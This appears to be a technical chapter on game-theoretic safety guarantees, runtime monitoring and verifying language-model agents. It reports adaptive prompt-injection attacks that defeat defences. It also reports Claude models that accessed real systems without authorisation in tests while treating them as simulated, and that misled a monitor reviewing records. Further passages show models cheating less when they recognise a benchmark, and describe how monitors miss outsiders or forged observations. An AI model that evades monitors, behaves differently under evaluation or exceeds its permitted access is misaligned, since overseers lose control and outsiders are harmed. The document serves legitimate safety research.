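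Strength in ordinary play can differ greatly from resistance to attack, as human results from 2026 show. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. He had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. The adversaries that Wang and colleagues developed needed no handicap, although they faced an older network.

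In August, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing in a deliberately foolish and confusing way, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. He said the idea came from weak programs built to defeat strong ones. The report, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), includes no record of such games, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments, but it fits the earlier finding that human experts can carry out the ring attack.

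Researchers have found similar weaknesses in cooperative games, but there the search has to be restricted, because a partner that refuses to cooperate can ruin any team's score without revealing anything about the policy under test. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) searches only for partners whose behaviour would make sense with some other teammate. One policy scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a partner found this way. It had learned to expect that two agents in each other's way would always pass clockwise.

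## Opponents and moves that the game leaves out

The adversaries that beat KataGo made only legal moves, so a complete model of Go would have included everything they did. Outside board games, no rule book lists all the moves. A certificate that holds "whatever the opponent does" covers only the actions that the modeller wrote down, because the opponent in the definition of value chooses only among those. A missing move can make the guarantee false even if every probability is exact and the agent follows the computed strategy.

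### Four kinds of omission

In the small game with five steps, the certified strategy takes the careful way when five or three steps are left and the quick way when one is left. This strategy guarantees 0.85. The table shows how much of that guarantee remains when reality includes something the game leaves out. The last column gives the value of a corrected game, for which the agent can choose a new strategy.

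| What the game leaves out | Example | Certified strategy | Corrected game |
|---|---|---|---|
| a party | an outsider can make any careful attempt fail permanently | 0 | 0.6 |
| an action | the opponent can stall in "exposed", which uses up a step and changes nothing else | 0 | 0.6 |
| information | the opponent knows the agent's whole plan in advance | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| tampering with observations | someone can make the agent believe that the job has succeeded | 0 | 0.85 |

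The outsider ruins the first careful attempt, so an agent that follows the certificate never succeeds. But the outsider cannot affect the quick way, and a modeller who knew about the outsider would solve the game again and get 0.6. The outsider's power therefore accounts for 0.25 of the loss, and the rest comes from leaving the outsider out of the game.

Stalling looks harmless because it never makes the job fail. The opponent simply repeats it until the deadline has passed.

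Giving the opponent extra information does not weaken the guarantee here, because the certified strategy is deterministic and the definition of value already lets the opponent know it. The guarantee fails if the model leaves out such information when a strategy depends on secrecy, as in the channel game when the opponent can predict the coin.

Tampering changes only what the agent sees, and the agent stops working because the job appears finished. The corrected game still has a value of 0.85, because the agent can ignore all reports and rely on its own count of the steps. This strategy works because every careful attempt takes exactly two steps and another attempt after the job is done has no effect. An agent that pays bills could not use it, since it might pay a bill twice.

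### A limit on interference

Suppose the outsider interferes with probability at most 0.01 at each step, whatever has happened before. As with the *k*ε bound, the loss over five steps is at most 0.05, so the certified strategy still guarantees at least 0.80. If the outsider can affect only careful attempts, it can interfere at only two of the five steps, and the loss is at most 0.02.

Solving the game shows what follows from the 0.01 limit on the outsider, but the evidence for that limit has to come from elsewhere, such as the design of a network or the results of attempts to break into it. Past frequencies of interference are weak evidence, because an outsider who has never interfered may have had no reason to.

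Another approach is to count how many disturbances a strategy can withstand. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) studies disturbances that override the controller's decisions, such as wind that pushes a drone sideways. It defines a strategy's breaking point as the smallest number of disturbances that makes the strategy fall short of its required probability of success, either on average or in the worst case.

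Suppose the small game requires a success probability of at least 0.8 and a disturbance ruins a careful attempt. An attacker can then break the requirement with at most one disturbance per run. The average needed is only about 0.06 per run, because ruining the first attempt with probability 0.06 lowers the success probability from 0.85 to just under 0.8.

Grover and colleagues offer this measure as a middle way between treating disturbances as random and treating them as fully adversarial. The modeller doesn't have to estimate how often disturbances occur, but still has to list what each one can do.

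### Giving unknown parties to the opponent

The most cautious remedy is to let the opponent make the outsider's moves as well. The value of 0.6 then covers both, and the agent takes the quick way. This is sound if the opponent gets every move the outsider has.

The drawback is a lower value. An agent that always takes the quick way gives up 0.25 in every run where no outsider appears. If the outsider could ruin the quick way too, the value would be 0, and the solver could not be used to separate sensible strategies from foolish ones.

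A limit on the outsider's moves can recover some of the loss. Suppose the outsider can only waste a careful attempt, by sending the agent back to "start" after one step. With five steps, the value is 0.6 if the outsider can do this any number of times. If it can do so only once per run, the modeller can record in the state whether it has done so, and backward induction then gives 0.80. The once-per-run limit therefore raises the value by 0.20, but someone has to justify assuming it.

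### Assumptions and guarantees

Assume-guarantee reasoning turns such limits into separate claims. An analyst proves that a component meets its requirement if its surroundings satisfy a stated assumption, and then proves that the surroundings satisfy that assumption.

*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives a rule of this kind for two components, where the output of one controls the other. To check the claim that event B has probability at least *q* whenever event A has probability at least *r*, an algorithm looks for a strategy that gives A probability at least *r* and B probability below *q*. If no such strategy exists, the claim is true.

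Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, illustrate a chain of such claims with a sender, a channel and a receiver:

1. The sender's message collides with another with probability below 0.1.
2. If so, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8.
3. If so, the receiver gets it with probability at least 0.7.

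Together these claims prove that the whole system delivers the message with probability at least 0.7. The analyst never has to build the combined model, which could be far larger than its parts.

In the small game, the assumption could be that the outsider interferes in at most 5 per cent of runs, which gives a guarantee of 0.80. Engineers might then try to prove that the firewall keeps interference within that limit. But that proof would need its own assumptions, such as that nobody has stolen an administrator's password, and the chain eventually ends in an unproved claim. The advantage of this approach over a single large model is that it makes the unproved claims explicit.

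According to *Compositional Synthesis of Modular Systems* (2021), most algorithms that construct strategies in this way either rely on the user to provide the assumptions or need compatible strategies for all the components in advance.

Mertens and colleagues show that the usual rules can also fail when probabilities are uncertain. This can happen if nature must fix the probabilities once and for all, if an uncertainty set leaves out mixtures of its own members, or if a common shortcut is used to combine the intervals of two components. The rules work if the sets include all such mixtures and nature may react to the past. Memory matters because a choice that depends on the present state of the whole system can appear, within one component, to depend on the past.

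### Alarms at run time

Another remedy is to watch the real system and raise an alarm when it departs from the model. Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, point out that one can check whether a model matches reality only by observing the system as it runs. Their monitor uses the model to predict each next state and scores the predictions, which shows only how well the model has fitted so far. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, explains that a monitor's verdict may be inconclusive because a system may run forever, but the monitor has seen only a finite part of the run.

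*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) presents monitors for models with uncertainty sets. A monitor works like the gambler in the confidence sequences described earlier, but no bet may be profitable on average under any distribution in the uncertainty set. It raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α times the starting amount, which happens with probability at most α if the model is right.

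The delay depends on how fast the wealth grows. If its logarithm grows by *g* per step on average, the alarm comes after about

ln(1/α) / *g* steps.

In one example, an agent moves left or right along a row of 13 cells, and a wind that the model omits makes it drift to the right. With α = 0.05, a monitor that already knew the true wind would need about 130 steps on average. Among monitors that had to learn what to bet on, the best needed about 350. One that learned each transition separately needed about 2,100.

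Some monitors may never detect the wind. When the agent moved left and right equally often, the errors in the two directions cancelled out for a monitor that recorded only the probability the model had assigned to each outcome. A monitor that also used the agent's position could still detect the wind.

Such delays are long compared with many deadlines. Suppose a sabotaged attempt in the small game succeeds with probability 0.7 instead of the assumed 0.85. Even a monitor that knows both numbers needs about 42 sabotaged attempts to raise an alarm at α = 0.05. Sabotage ends the game, so each run provides at most one such attempt, and the monitor needs at least that many runs. The current run will be over before the alarm is raised, so the monitor can protect only later runs.

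An outcome that the model rules out triggers an alarm at once, but the alarm may come too late. If an outsider makes a careful attempt fail permanently, the job has already failed when the alarm comes. If the outsider only sends the agent back to "start", the alarm comes with four steps left and the agent can switch to the quick way. An agent that follows the certified strategy until an alarm, then takes the quick way, guarantees 0.85 if no outsider exists and 0.6 if one can waste any number of careful attempts. Taking the quick way from the start gives 0.6 in both cases. The monitor is useful here because a good action is still available after the alarm.

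A monitor cannot detect an outsider who has not acted yet, and an outsider who waits for the one run that matters will leave no trace in the earlier runs. It also cannot detect forged observations if they look normal and it has no other source to check them against.

### Prompt injection

AI agents that read e-mails, web pages or program code face prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in the material and the agent follows them instead of the user's request. A game between only the agent and its user would leave out the attacker, who acts through the agent's observations.

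Developers have often tested defences against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each defence. They tested 12 defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round a model's rules. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

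One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, to keep the model working on it. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against this defence, but an automated search that rewrote its attacks in response to failures succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against a model trained on example attacks, the search raised the success rate from 2 to 96 per cent. Separate programs that scan text for attacks did little better, and even the most resistant one let through 71 per cent of attacks.

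Another defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to check whether the text still triggers the same actions. The search beat this defence 76 per cent of the time without information about how it worked, and 95 per cent with that information.

People did even better than the automated search. In a contest, more than 500 participants together found a successful attack in every scenario, including a selected set in which the search succeeded in 69 per cent.

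Adaptive attackers move second, like the opponent in the definition of value, while an opponent limited to a fixed list of attacks commits first. The attackers in these tests had ample computing power, so the results show what a determined attacker can achieve but don't measure how often real attackers succeed.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it. By this standard, 8,648 attempts succeeded. Every model failed at least sometimes, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since appeared, and these rates may not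 apply to them.

Using 0.5 per cent as the limit on interference per step would be a mistake because an attacker can try again. At that success rate, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 0.63. Successes in the contest rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants did not seem to be running out of ideas.

The rules made attacks easier by letting attackers see the conversation and know exactly which action to trigger, which real attackers often could not do. But the rules also limited attackers to one message and kept them from adapting to the agent's replies within a conversation.

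### Tests that reached real systems

A model can also leave out some of the agent's own moves. In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connected.

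The testers assumed that the situation involved only an agent and a simulated target. In fact, the agent could also affect outside organisations that had no part in the test. Any proof that the agent could not harm outsiders from inside the simulation would have depended on the false assumption that the simulation was isolated from them.

The wrong boundary only partly explains what the models did. When Anthropic published its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in July, it regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Another decided that it was inside a copy of the internet and stopped when it realised that it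 was not.

In the most serious case, a model kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Researchers showed the evidence from that run, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the same model, which judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged signs of the real internet in only about 1 per cent of its actions. More hints that the systems were real made the model mention the possibility more often but hardly changed what it did. It abandoned its original route only when told unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, and in 22 per cent of those trials it went looking for a simulated alternative.

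Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its newer monitors, which block actions before they happen, caught such behaviour reliably. Another monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of actions in the most serious run, because the written reasoning of the model it was checking led it to conclude that the systems were simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent.

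Finding the runs that had crossed the boundary was also difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three incidents, but missed a set of runs with internet access that contained the fourth. A later scan of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity.

Correcting the network settings would not prevent every such incident. According to Anthropic's first report, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The testers had set up a boundary, but it did not rule out every action that could cross it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers knew the model had internet access because they had given it on purpose, but the model still took unauthorised actions online.

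### Can a model of the world support safety guarantees?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes basing the safety of advanced AI on proofs about a model of its surroundings. In this proposal, a world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee might be an upper limit on the probability of harm. A stochastic game could serve as the world model, with backward induction as the verifier.

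Under the proposal, the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more than could really happen. One way to do this is to let the opponent control unknown parties.

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the real world rarely fits such a model. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which a program could derive what will happen. Even with such rules, a prover would need data about the starting conditions accurate enough for strong guarantees, which Dickson considers very hard to obtain. Hatfield-Dodds makes a milder criticism in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He supports formal verification as one approach among several, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

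Dalrymple and colleagues offer a partial answer by arguing that the world model need not be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people will use the system. Guaranteeing that a program never writes outside its own memory does not require a model of biology, but guaranteeing that an agent with internet access never causes serious harm may require a model of almost everything the agent could affect. Allowing for more than could happen helps when the modeller knows what is uncertain, but it does not reveal effects that nobody has thought of. If the modeller tries to cover those effects by allowing anything to happen, the guarantee becomes useless, as in the small game when the outsider can ruin both ways of doing the job.

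Max Tegmark goes further in his talk *Provably Safe AI*, arguing that selling artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety limits should be illegal, as it is with drugs. To illustrate what is possible, he gives what he calls a toy example, a program that extracts an algorithm for addition from a neural network and proves that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly. This example avoids Dickson's objection because arithmetic has exact rules and no outsiders. The comparison with drugs supports requiring quantitative limits, but drug regulators get their numbers largely from trials on people, not from proofs about a model of the body.

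Safeguarded AI, the largest test of these ideas, has changed direction. The £59 million programme is run by ARIA, a British public agency that funds research. Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that AI could work in important industries under mathematical guarantees. The aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that check its actions against such guarantees.

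In November 2025, Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* why ARIA had dropped the part of the programme meant to develop specialised AI systems. General models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and verification. It later cancelled a planned funding round for applications that control physical processes. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because AI progress had falsified one of the programme's founding hypotheses, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

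Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis*. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. Energy grids, supply chains and medical devices remain longer-term aims.

ARIA did not say it made the change because the world proved too hard to model, so the change does not settle the dispute with Dickson. But it moves the work to systems where his objection is weaker, because engineers can inspect a program's code in a way they cannot inspect a hospital or a power market. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

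The new plan also includes checks on the model itself. Ammann notes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust increasingly depends on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to examine these carefully. She wants tools that expose hidden assumptions, and monitors that check during operation whether observations still fit the model. ARIA's 2026 call for cybersecurity projects had one track for building and verifying critical components and another for adversarial evaluation.

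## Language-model agents as players

A language-model agent reads text, such as a user's request, web pages and the results of its earlier actions, and writes text that a program turns into actions such as sending an e-mail or running a command. The agent fits the definition of a strategy because it gives each history a probability distribution over next actions. An analyst could in principle fix that strategy and solve the opponent's MDP, as with any other policy, but nobody can write that MDP down in practice.

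### Why the full model is out of reach

The agent's next action can depend on anything in the text so far, so the state has to contain all of it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and word parts), there are 10<sup>5000</sup> possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and small differences between them can matter. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the same agent can comply with data-protection law in one conversation and break it in another, with no change to its code, instructions or network weights.

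The list of actions is just as long. The agent in the small game chooses between two moves, but an agent that sends e-mail has a different action for every message it could write. If it can also write and run programs, the modeller has to work out what each possible program does.

The company that provides the language model may replace it with a newer version, and observations of the old version then describe a strategy the agent no longer uses. An analyst needs the version to stay fixed, or has to measure again after every change.

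Even a fixed version of a language-model agent is hard to analyse except by sampling. Programs can bound the outputs of a small network over a whole region of states, but Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, considers exhaustive verification infeasible for networks as large as modern language models. Running an agent several hundred times on the same text gives a fair estimate of how it responds to that text, but in real use the same long text almost never occurs twice.

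Small tasks avoid most of these problems. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool that works much like COOL-MC, except that it describes each state in words and prompts a language model for the action. Storm can then compute exact probabilities because each prompt contains only the current state and the agent keeps no memory of earlier steps, although most real agents need that memory.

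### What a small state leaves out

For larger tasks, researchers replace the full text with a few facts, such as the stage of the task, the permissions the agent holds and the last tool it called, so many histories share one state. For example, the state of an agent booking a hotel might record that it is comparing hotels, has permission to pay and last used the tool for reading a page. The model can show how often the agent goes from reading to paying and whether it ever pays without permission, but not what the page said.

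For example, one history may reach this state after the agent reads an ordinary hotel page, and another after it reads a page with a hidden instruction to send a deposit to a stranger (a prompt injection). If the agent sends the money with probability 0 after the ordinary page and 0.2 after the injected one, and 1 in 100 recorded runs includes an injected page, the learned probability is 0.002. This average is correct for the recorded runs but wrong after either page, and an attacker who plants the instruction every time raises the true probability to 0.2.

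The modeller could add a fact to the state, such as "the page contains instructions for the agent". But someone has to think of that fact, and a program has to detect it reliably.

A safer approach is to let the opponent choose among all the histories that share a state, as in the coarse model of easy and hard jobs. The modeller then needs the highest probability, over all possible texts, that the agent sends the money. Nobody knows this number for a language model, and without evidence the only safe assumption is that it is 1.

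### Predicting unsafe behaviour from 30 runs

Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, use a small state despite its risks and test how well it works in practice. Their system, which first appeared as Pro2Guard, learns a Markov chain by counting the transitions between states in 30 recorded runs of a task. Each state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. While the agent works, the system uses PRISM to compute the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold.

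One test used a simulated household agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The system either stopped the agent or added a warning to its instructions and let it continue.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
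| warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs but reduced the number of completed tasks by more than four-fifths. Warnings offered a better trade-off between safety and task completion. For every 100 completed tasks, there were 68 unsafe runs without the system, 29 with warnings, and 25 with the strictest stopping rule. Each check took less than 0.05 seconds.

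Some of the lost tasks may result from ProbGuard filling gaps in its data by adding one imaginary observation of every possible transition. Suppose a state has three possible next states, one of them unsafe, and the agent has left it ten times without ever moving to the unsafe one. The chain still gives the unsafe transition a probability of 1/13. Two such steps lower the predicted probability of staying safe to (12/13)², or about 0.85, which triggers an intervention at a threshold of 0.9.

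ProbGuard doesn't depend on how an agent chooses its actions, so Wang and Wei also applied it to Apollo, a driving system that does not use a language model. In seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, ProbGuard always gave a warning beforehand. Wang and Wei measured false alarms separately, in scenarios that stayed safe.

| Threshold | False alarms | Shortest warning | Longest warning |
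|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.01 s | 15.84 s |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.01 s | 23.02 s |
| 0.7 | 100% | 0.77 s | 38.66 s |

The 38.66-second warning comes from a setting that also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so an alarm at that setting does not help distinguish safe scenarios from unsafe ones. At the setting without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The shortest came 0.01 seconds before it, which is less than the roughly 0.1 seconds a single check takes.

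Thirty runs are too few for a formal guarantee. Wang and Wei calculate that limiting the error to 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence would take between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household tasks. Even then, the guarantee would cover only errors from limited data, not errors from a state that leaves out something important, as in the hotel example. The warnings also change the text the agent reads, so a chain learned from runs without warnings may no longer describe the agent after the first warning.

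### Models that grow during operation

Koohestani's system, AgentGuard, learns an MDP while the agent runs. A developer defines the states by hand, such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug" for an agent that repairs software. The actions are the agent's tools. AgentGuard updates the transition frequencies after each tool call, and the model checker Storm periodically recomputes values such as the highest probability of a successful repair and the lowest expected number of steps. The developer can set limits on these values that trigger an alert or stop the agent. The paper shows that the parts work together but does not report detection rates, warning times or false alarms.

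In *TriCEGAR*, Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026) let a program choose the states. It builds a decision tree from questions such as "have the tests passed?", preferring those that best predict which tool the agent will call next. The program also flags runs that are very unlikely under the learned model. The demonstration used 1,000 randomly generated runs of reading and writing files. The software did not yet include a planned step to split states that prove too coarse.

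TriCEGAR reports the lowest probability of failure over all the ways the agent could choose its tools. A low value is not evidence of safety. If one tool never causes a failure and another causes one with probability 0.3, the minimum is 0 even if the agent always uses the second tool. A high minimum does justify an alarm, because no choice of tools avoids the danger. An analyst who wants evidence of safety needs the highest probability of failure, computed in a model that includes every possible transition. TriCEGAR treats transitions it has not yet observed as impossible, so its model may leave some out.

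*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) checks whether the chosen states are good enough. Its program groups similar steps into states, learns a Markov chain from half of the runs, and predicts the probability of success within each number of steps for the other half. It also tests whether knowing the previous state improves the predictions, which would mean the current state leaves out something relevant. On seven simulated sets of runs, the largest error in the predicted probabilities was 0.053. The paper leaves tests on full records from SWE-bench, a widely used test of software repair, for later work. A chain that passes these checks fits runs like the recorded ones, but an attacker can produce runs unlike them.

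Two papers from August 2026 also make such models easier to build. *Automata from Agent Traces* builds compact state machines from eight data sets within milliseconds and uses them to predict failures and stop runs early. *ATLAS* uses a language model to help choose the states.

### The missing opponent

None of these learned models includes an opponent as a player. Their probabilities average over what users, websites and tools did in the recorded runs, so the models treat the actions of any opponent among them as chance.

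Recorded attacks are only a partial remedy. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replays attacks from existing benchmarks, including some that spread the harm over several harmless-looking tool calls. It concludes that the usefulness of formal monitoring depends as much on what the logs contain as on what the formulas can express. For instance, if a log omits the recipient of an e-mail, no formula can check who received it. Recorded attackers also cannot adapt to the monitor.

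*AgentGuard* names stochastic games and PRISM-games as future work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey published in August 2026, found that only one study of probabilistic safety, ProbGuard, met its criteria.

Work on jailbreaking comes closer to a two-player game. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) builds a game tree in which an attacker writes prompts and a language model replies. A program tries prompts on the model and extends the tree after safe or evasive replies. It abandons a branch after a refusal and ends the search after a successful attack. The tree contains only prompts the program has tried, so solving it gives no guarantee against other prompts. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) proposes several kinds of games for cybersecurity, including stochastic games. None of these works computes a probability of success that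 a language-model agent can guarantee against every opponent.

### Agents that recognise tests

Developers often collect runs in tests before they release an agent. If the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, the probabilities learned from those runs may be wrong for real use. None of the small states described above includes this suspicion, although it is part of the history.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before their release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网 reports that in 96 per cent of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

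Testers therefore cannot assume that this model mistakes a test for real use. But the figure does not show that the model believed it was in a test 96 per cent of the time, that it changed its behaviour, or that it can tell tests from real use. If the same thought occurs in 96 per cent of real runs, it cannot be used to tell them apart from tests, and the test runs might still be representative.

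More direct evidence about behaviour comes from an audit in which Anthropic looked for signs of such suspicion inside its models, discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The signs were connected to a concrete choice the model made in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

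*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured the size of the change for a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. On a task that tempts models to cheat, it cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The results come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative. If the difference for Fable 5.2 held elsewhere, a chain learned from runs that the agent recognised as tests would underestimate the risk in other runs by a factor of about five.

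The 2026 incidents involved the opposite mistake, taking real targets for simulated ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that this mistake recurred frequently in a replication of one of the incidents. To capture it, a state would have to record both the agent's actual surroundings and what the agent believes about them.

Learning the probabilities from records of real use avoids the difference between tests and deployment. But any harm in those records has already happened, and the probabilities still average over the people who used the agent.

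### Verifying the interface instead

An analyst can also avoid modelling the language model. The agent affects the outside world through an interface, a program that carries out its actions. If the interface permits only certain actions, the analyst can treat the model as a player that may choose any of them at any time, and check that no sequence of choices leads to harm. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) takes this approach, describing the tool calls a model can make but nothing inside the model.

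In the hotel example, the interface could refuse any payment that goes to an account the user has not approved or brings total spending above £200. The state needs to include only the amount spent and the list of approved accounts. The agent then cannot pay the stranger or spend more than £200. This guarantee holds even if prompt injection gives an attacker complete control of the agent, because the attacker can still choose only permitted actions. It also holds if the provider changes the model, and it requires no samples of the model's behaviour.

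The game treats the language model's choices as the opponent's moves. This can rule out harm, but it makes success hard to guarantee. If the agent in the small game could also wait, it might wait until the deadline, so its guaranteed probability of success would be 0.

An interface that can act on its own can guarantee more. Suppose it forbids the careful way when fewer than three steps are left, and takes the quick way itself if the agent is still at "start" with one step left. With five steps, the job then succeeds with probability at least 0.6, whatever the model and the opponent do. A shield that permits only optimal actions would raise this bound to 0.85, but would leave the model no real choices.

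The more legitimate jobs need a forbidden action, the less useful the agent is. If one booking in ten involves an account that the user has not approved, the agent cannot finish those bookings alone. It can ask the user, but this saves the user less time, and the guarantee then depends on the user noticing a bad request. Broader permissions make the agent more useful but weaken the guarantee. An agent that may run any program can do whatever those programs can do, so the interface has to restrict their effects too.

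Some restrictions, such as "do not send personal data", depend on what a message means, so the interface has to rely on detectors that make mistakes. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, compute an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The limit holds however the detectors' mistakes are correlated. Suppose a leak gets through only if two detectors both miss it, and each misses one leak in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one leak in 100 gets through. If they miss the same leaks, one in ten gets through, so the safe limit is one in ten.

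The method of Solko-Breslin and colleagues balanced security and usefulness better than earlier methods on standard benchmarks. The limit still depends on each detector's error rate, which an attacker can raise by searching for messages the detector misses, as the adaptive attacks on text scanners did.

The proof also requires every action to pass through the interface. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* makes this its only structural assumption about the software that runs the agent. A similar assumption, that a test environment was isolated, failed in the 2026 incidents. Engineers can at least test the interface assumption by inspecting the code and network settings it depends on, and by trying to bypass the interface before they give an agent access to it.
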